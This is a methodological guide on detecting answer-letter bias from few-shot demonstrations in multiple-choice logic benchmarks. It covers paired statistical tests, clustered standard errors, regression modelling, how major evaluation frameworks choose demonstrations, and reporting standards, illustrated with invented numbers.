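Running a logic test with the questions deleted and the real options kept is a useful check for memorised answers or clues in the options, but it does not measure the effect of a letter pattern. Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Question Really Matter?*, gave 17 open models only the options from six tests. Almost all of the models kept more than half of their normal accuracy on MMLU. Shuffling the options barely changed the results (the average on ARC went from 38.4% to 38.2%), and experiments that trained models on test questions suggested that memorised questions were the main cause. In algebra and logic subjects, where the options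 are often very similar, the models scored close to chance.

### Comparing two conditions question by question

Suppose a tester uses the cheaper version and asks each of 500 questions once with balanced demonstrations and once with mismatched ones, keeping the test options in the same order. The invented results are:

| | Right when mismatched | Wrong when mismatched |
|---|---|---|
| Right when balanced | 360 | 40 |
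| Wrong when balanced | 22 | 78 |

Accuracy falls from 80.0% to 76.4%. If the letters made no difference, each of the 62 questions with different outcomes would be equally likely to favor either condition, and a split at least as uneven as 40 to 22 would occur 3.0% of the time. This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test, which Ku used for the shuffled LSAT questions. It is more accurate than the χ² formula when few answers change.

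The standard error of the paired difference is 1.6 points, which gives a 95% interval from 0.5 to 6.7 points. If the tester treated the two scores as coming from different questions, the standard error would be 2.6 points and the interval would include zero. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends paired comparisons for this reason.

An equivalence test needs a margin that the tester chose before seeing the results. With a margin of 2 points, the 90% interval would have to lie entirely between −2 and 2, and here it runs from 1.0 to 6.2. If the changed answers had split evenly, 31 to 31, the interval would still have been too wide, extending 2.6 points either side of zero. With this many changing answers, the tester would need at least 840 questions to establish equivalence, and about three times that for an 80% chance of doing so if the true difference is zero. If only 5% of the answers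 changed, the minimum would be about 340.

So far, the letters have lowered accuracy, but tie-breaking alone could have done this. Suppose the tester also runs the full design and finds 300 questions that the model answered correctly under all 16 balanced prompts. The model then gets 4 of them wrong in a fresh balanced run and 15 wrong in a mismatched run, with 2 wrong in both. That leaves 13 questions missed only in the mismatched run and 2 missed only in the balanced run, and a split this uneven would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. If the 15 wrong answers in the mismatched run were spread evenly over the wrong letters, 5 would be at the demonstrations' letter. If 12 are, the pattern has very probably overridden answers that the model could work out.

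When each question has 16 answers per condition, the tester can calculate each question's share of correct answers in both conditions, subtract one share from the other, and average the differences over the questions. The standard error of that average is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of questions. To compare the four sequences under a single rotation, the tester could use Cochran's Q test, which extends McNemar's test to more than two conditions.

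Testing many conditions will turn up some differences by chance. Ku compared three prompt wordings on the 77 questions of the April 2025 LSAT, and one of the eight models scored 53.2%, 59.7% and 70.1% under the different wordings (p = 0.010). On 1,037 other questions the difference disappeared (p = 0.62). The tester should therefore name one main comparison in advance and treat the others as exploratory.

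*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adds a null test that compares two samples from the same model. If the analysis finds a difference between two identical balanced runs more often than it should, the analysis or the scoring is faulty.

### Why 8,000 answers are not 8,000 independent results

A model tends to get an easy question right in most of its 16 versions and a hard one wrong in most of them. The second answer to a question therefore provides less new information than an answer to a new question. If any two answers to the same question have a correlation of ρ, then m answers per question increase the variance of the average by a factor of

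```
1 + (m − 1) × ρ
```

compared with independent answers. With m = 16 and ρ = 0.45, the factor is 7.75, so 8,000 answers are worth about 1,030 independent ones. At 70% accuracy, the standard error is 1.4 points and not the 0.5 that a calculation from 8,000 independent answers would give. The cheapest version, with 500 answers, has a standard error of 2.0 points. Sixteen times as many calls thus reduce the uncertainty in average accuracy by only about 30%.

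The value of 0.45 is realistic, though perhaps a little high. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested models on the same items under five kinds of pressure to change their answers, and differences between items accounted for about 45% of the variance. That figure is on the log-odds scale, and the correlation between answers scored as right or wrong is usually somewhat lower.

Such errors are common. *evalci* (2026), which describes a free Python library for these calculations, notes that correct standard errors can be more than three times as large as the usual ones when a tester samples several answers per question. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites a 2026 finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

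The simplest remedy is a bootstrap over questions. The tester draws 500 questions at random with replacement, takes all the answers to each one, recalculates the result, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. Several LSAT logic-game questions often share one set of rules, so for those the tester should draw whole games instead of single questions.

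The sample for a claim about language models in general is the set of models tested, so Ok and colleagues resample whole models. A result from 8,000 answers by one model supports conclusions about that model only.

### A regression for frequency and recency

When all four demonstrations have the same answer, that answer is both the most frequent and the most recent. A regression over all the conditions can estimate the two effects separately. It gives each option a score:

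```
score(option) = appeal of its text + preference for its letter
                + β × n + λ × last

P(option) = exp(score) / Σ exp(scores of all options)
```

Here n is the number of demonstrations whose answer is the option's letter, and "last" is 1 if the final demonstration's answer is that letter and 0 otherwise. The appeal of the option's text is the question effect, which stays the same wherever the option appears.

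For example, let β = 0.2 and λ = 0.3, and suppose the correct option is at B and the only serious competing option is at A. The table gives the probability of choosing the correct option when the model has no preference between the two letters.

| Text favours B by | All demonstrations B | Balanced, neither letter last | All demonstrations A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.0% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| 4 | 99.4% | 98.2% | 94.8% |

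The same shift of 1.1 changes the undecided question by 25 points and the nearly certain one by at most 3.4, so the formula approximates tie-breaking without a special term for it. If the mismatched runs changed answers to well-known questions much more often than the fitted formula predicts, that would be evidence of a stronger override.

In the balanced runs n is always 1, so they determine λ. The single-letter runs determine 4β + λ, and subtracting λ leaves the frequency effect. This assumes that each additional demonstration has the same effect, which is doubtful because Liu found a sudden collapse when the last of eight labels also became "cat". Adding the sequences BBBA, CCCB, DDDC and AAAD tests this assumption. With the values above, BBBA should favour B over A by 2 × 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.1.

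Most software for mixed-effects models can fit a simpler version whose outcome is whether the answer was right. *Talked Out of the Truth* used such a model, with a random intercept for each question. This treats the questions' difficulties as draws from a common distribution, which prevents infinite estimates for questions that the language model always gets right. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) gives sample code and advises testers to consider also letting the effect of a condition vary between questions. That suits this design because an answer pattern should matter more on questions where the language model is undecided.

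A tester who pools results from several models also has to account for the differences between them. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025), a study of prompt formats for questions about images, did this by giving each combination of model and dataset its own random effect.

### How evaluation standards and software choose demonstrations

OLMES comes closest to controlling the answer letters. Gu and colleagues provide five fixed demonstrations for each of ten tests and avoid sets such as four As and one B. They go through the training questions in batches of ten, skip questions that are ambiguous or whose answer letter has come up too often, and reorder the rest so that the first five cover all the letters. With four options, one letter still has to occur twice. Every question in a test gets the same sequence of demonstrations, so one can't detect any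 remaining recency bias from the results.

Gu and colleagues tested whether the scores were stable by replacing three of the five demonstrations, changing the prompt's punctuation and wording, or doing both. For five models and three tests, the average over the four versions differed from the original score by at most 1.4 points. The demonstrations in every version covered the answer letters well, so this result doesn't show how an uneven set would affect scores. Gu and colleagues expect larger differences with randomly drawn demonstrations, partly because the answer letters may be uneven.

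OLMES also considered running every rotation of the answer options but judged the gain too small to justify the extra computation, because the tests have fairly balanced keys and it reports the higher of the lettered score and the cloze score. For a weak model that always answers B, the reported score would therefore usually be the cloze score. The argument works less well for stronger models, whose lettered score is normally the higher one and can still include some letter preference. None of the ten tests in OLMES is a deductive logic test.

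HELM chooses five demonstrations that cover the possible classes and uses them for every test question. It runs the test three times, drawing a new set of demonstrations each time. *HELMET* (2024), a test of how models use long prompts, arranges demonstrations in rounds, each with one example per label in random order. This evens out the label frequencies but leaves the last label to chance. The testing software from SB Intuitions, a Japanese AI company, includes a sampler that groups examples by label before drawing from them. It uses the first reference answer as the label, so on a logic test it balances the answer letters only if the reference answer is the letter and not the text of the option.

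The lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used open-source program, has no such rule. According to its *Task Configuration Reference*, the sampler draws demonstrations at random by default but can instead take the first ones in the list. The program's *Task Class* source code calls the sampler again for every test question. If the four letters are equally common in the source questions, 41% of randomly drawn five-shot prompts will have the same letter at least three times, and 6% at least four times. Over many questions these patterns favour each letter about equally, but they add noise, and an overriding effect would still lower the score. The default random seed, 1234 according to the *CLI Reference*, makes the draws repeatable but not balanced.

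The same program can run the balanced design, because it accepts a fixed list of demonstrations. Each of the 16 combinations needs a short file like this one, in which the answers 0, 1, 3 and 2 stand for A, B, D and C:

```
include: logic_base.yaml
task: logic_ABDC_rotation0
num_fewshot: 4
process_docs: !function utils.rotate_0
fewshot_config:
  sampler: first_n
  samples:
    - {question: "...", choices: [...], answer: 0}
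    - {question: "...", choices: [...], answer: 1}
    - {question: "...", choices: [...], answer: 3}
    - {question: "...", choices: [...], answer: 2}
```

The tester has to write the function that rotates the test options and should print a few finished prompts to check that the function does not change the demonstrations. The `--log_samples` flag saves every prompt and output for later analysis.

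### Current use of few-shot logic tests

Some current logic tests don't use demonstrations. Ku's LSAT study uses none, and neither does EvalScope by default for LogiQA. The lm-evaluation-harness also uses none unless the task or the tester specifies them. These cases don't show how many developers still include few-shot logic scores in their 2026 model reports.

Few-shot prompts remain useful for base models, which learn the answer format from the examples, and OLMES uses them for this purpose. Ku's results show that reasoning models need demonstrations less, so a tester who only wants to measure these models' logical ability can avoid answer patterns by omitting the demonstrations. The balanced design is for cases where demonstrations are necessary or their effect is the subject of the study.

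### What a report of results should state

Another tester should be able to rebuild every prompt. The report should therefore include:

- the name and version of the test, the number of questions, and the number of correct answers at each letter
- the full text of the demonstrations, their answer letters in order, and where they came from
- whether all test questions had the same demonstrations, and otherwise the software version and random seed
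- how the tester placed the test options, and how many prompts each question received
- whether the model answered directly or reasoned first, and with which settings
- how the tester read the answers, and how many were invalid

Reasoning settings can affect accuracy more than the answer letters do. When Ku turned off the thinking phase in two leading models, accuracy fell by up to 8 points, mostly on logical reasoning.

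The test needs a stated rule for handling invalid answers because they come in several kinds. Molfese and colleagues list refusals, unfinished outputs, reasoning that supports C followed by a final answer of "A", and answers that combine one option's letter with another option's text. The last kind is worth counting separately, since a model that copies a demonstration's letter might still write out the text of the option it had worked out.

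For the results, the report should give accuracy in every condition, the number of answers that changed in each direction, the flip rate, and the share of answers at each letter. It should say which comparison and which equivalence margin the tester fixed in advance, and whether the intervals allow for repeated questions. If the tester calibrated the probabilities, the uncorrected results belong in the report as well. For the invented example, the main result could read:

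With balanced demonstrations, the model answered 80.0% of 500 questions correctly. It scored 76.4% when all four demonstrations had the same answer letter and the test question's correct answer was a different letter. The difference was 3.6 points (95% interval 0.5 to 6.7). The model got 40 questions right only in the balanced run and 22 only in the mismatched run. These results do not establish that the two scores are equivalent within 2 points, the margin set in advance.
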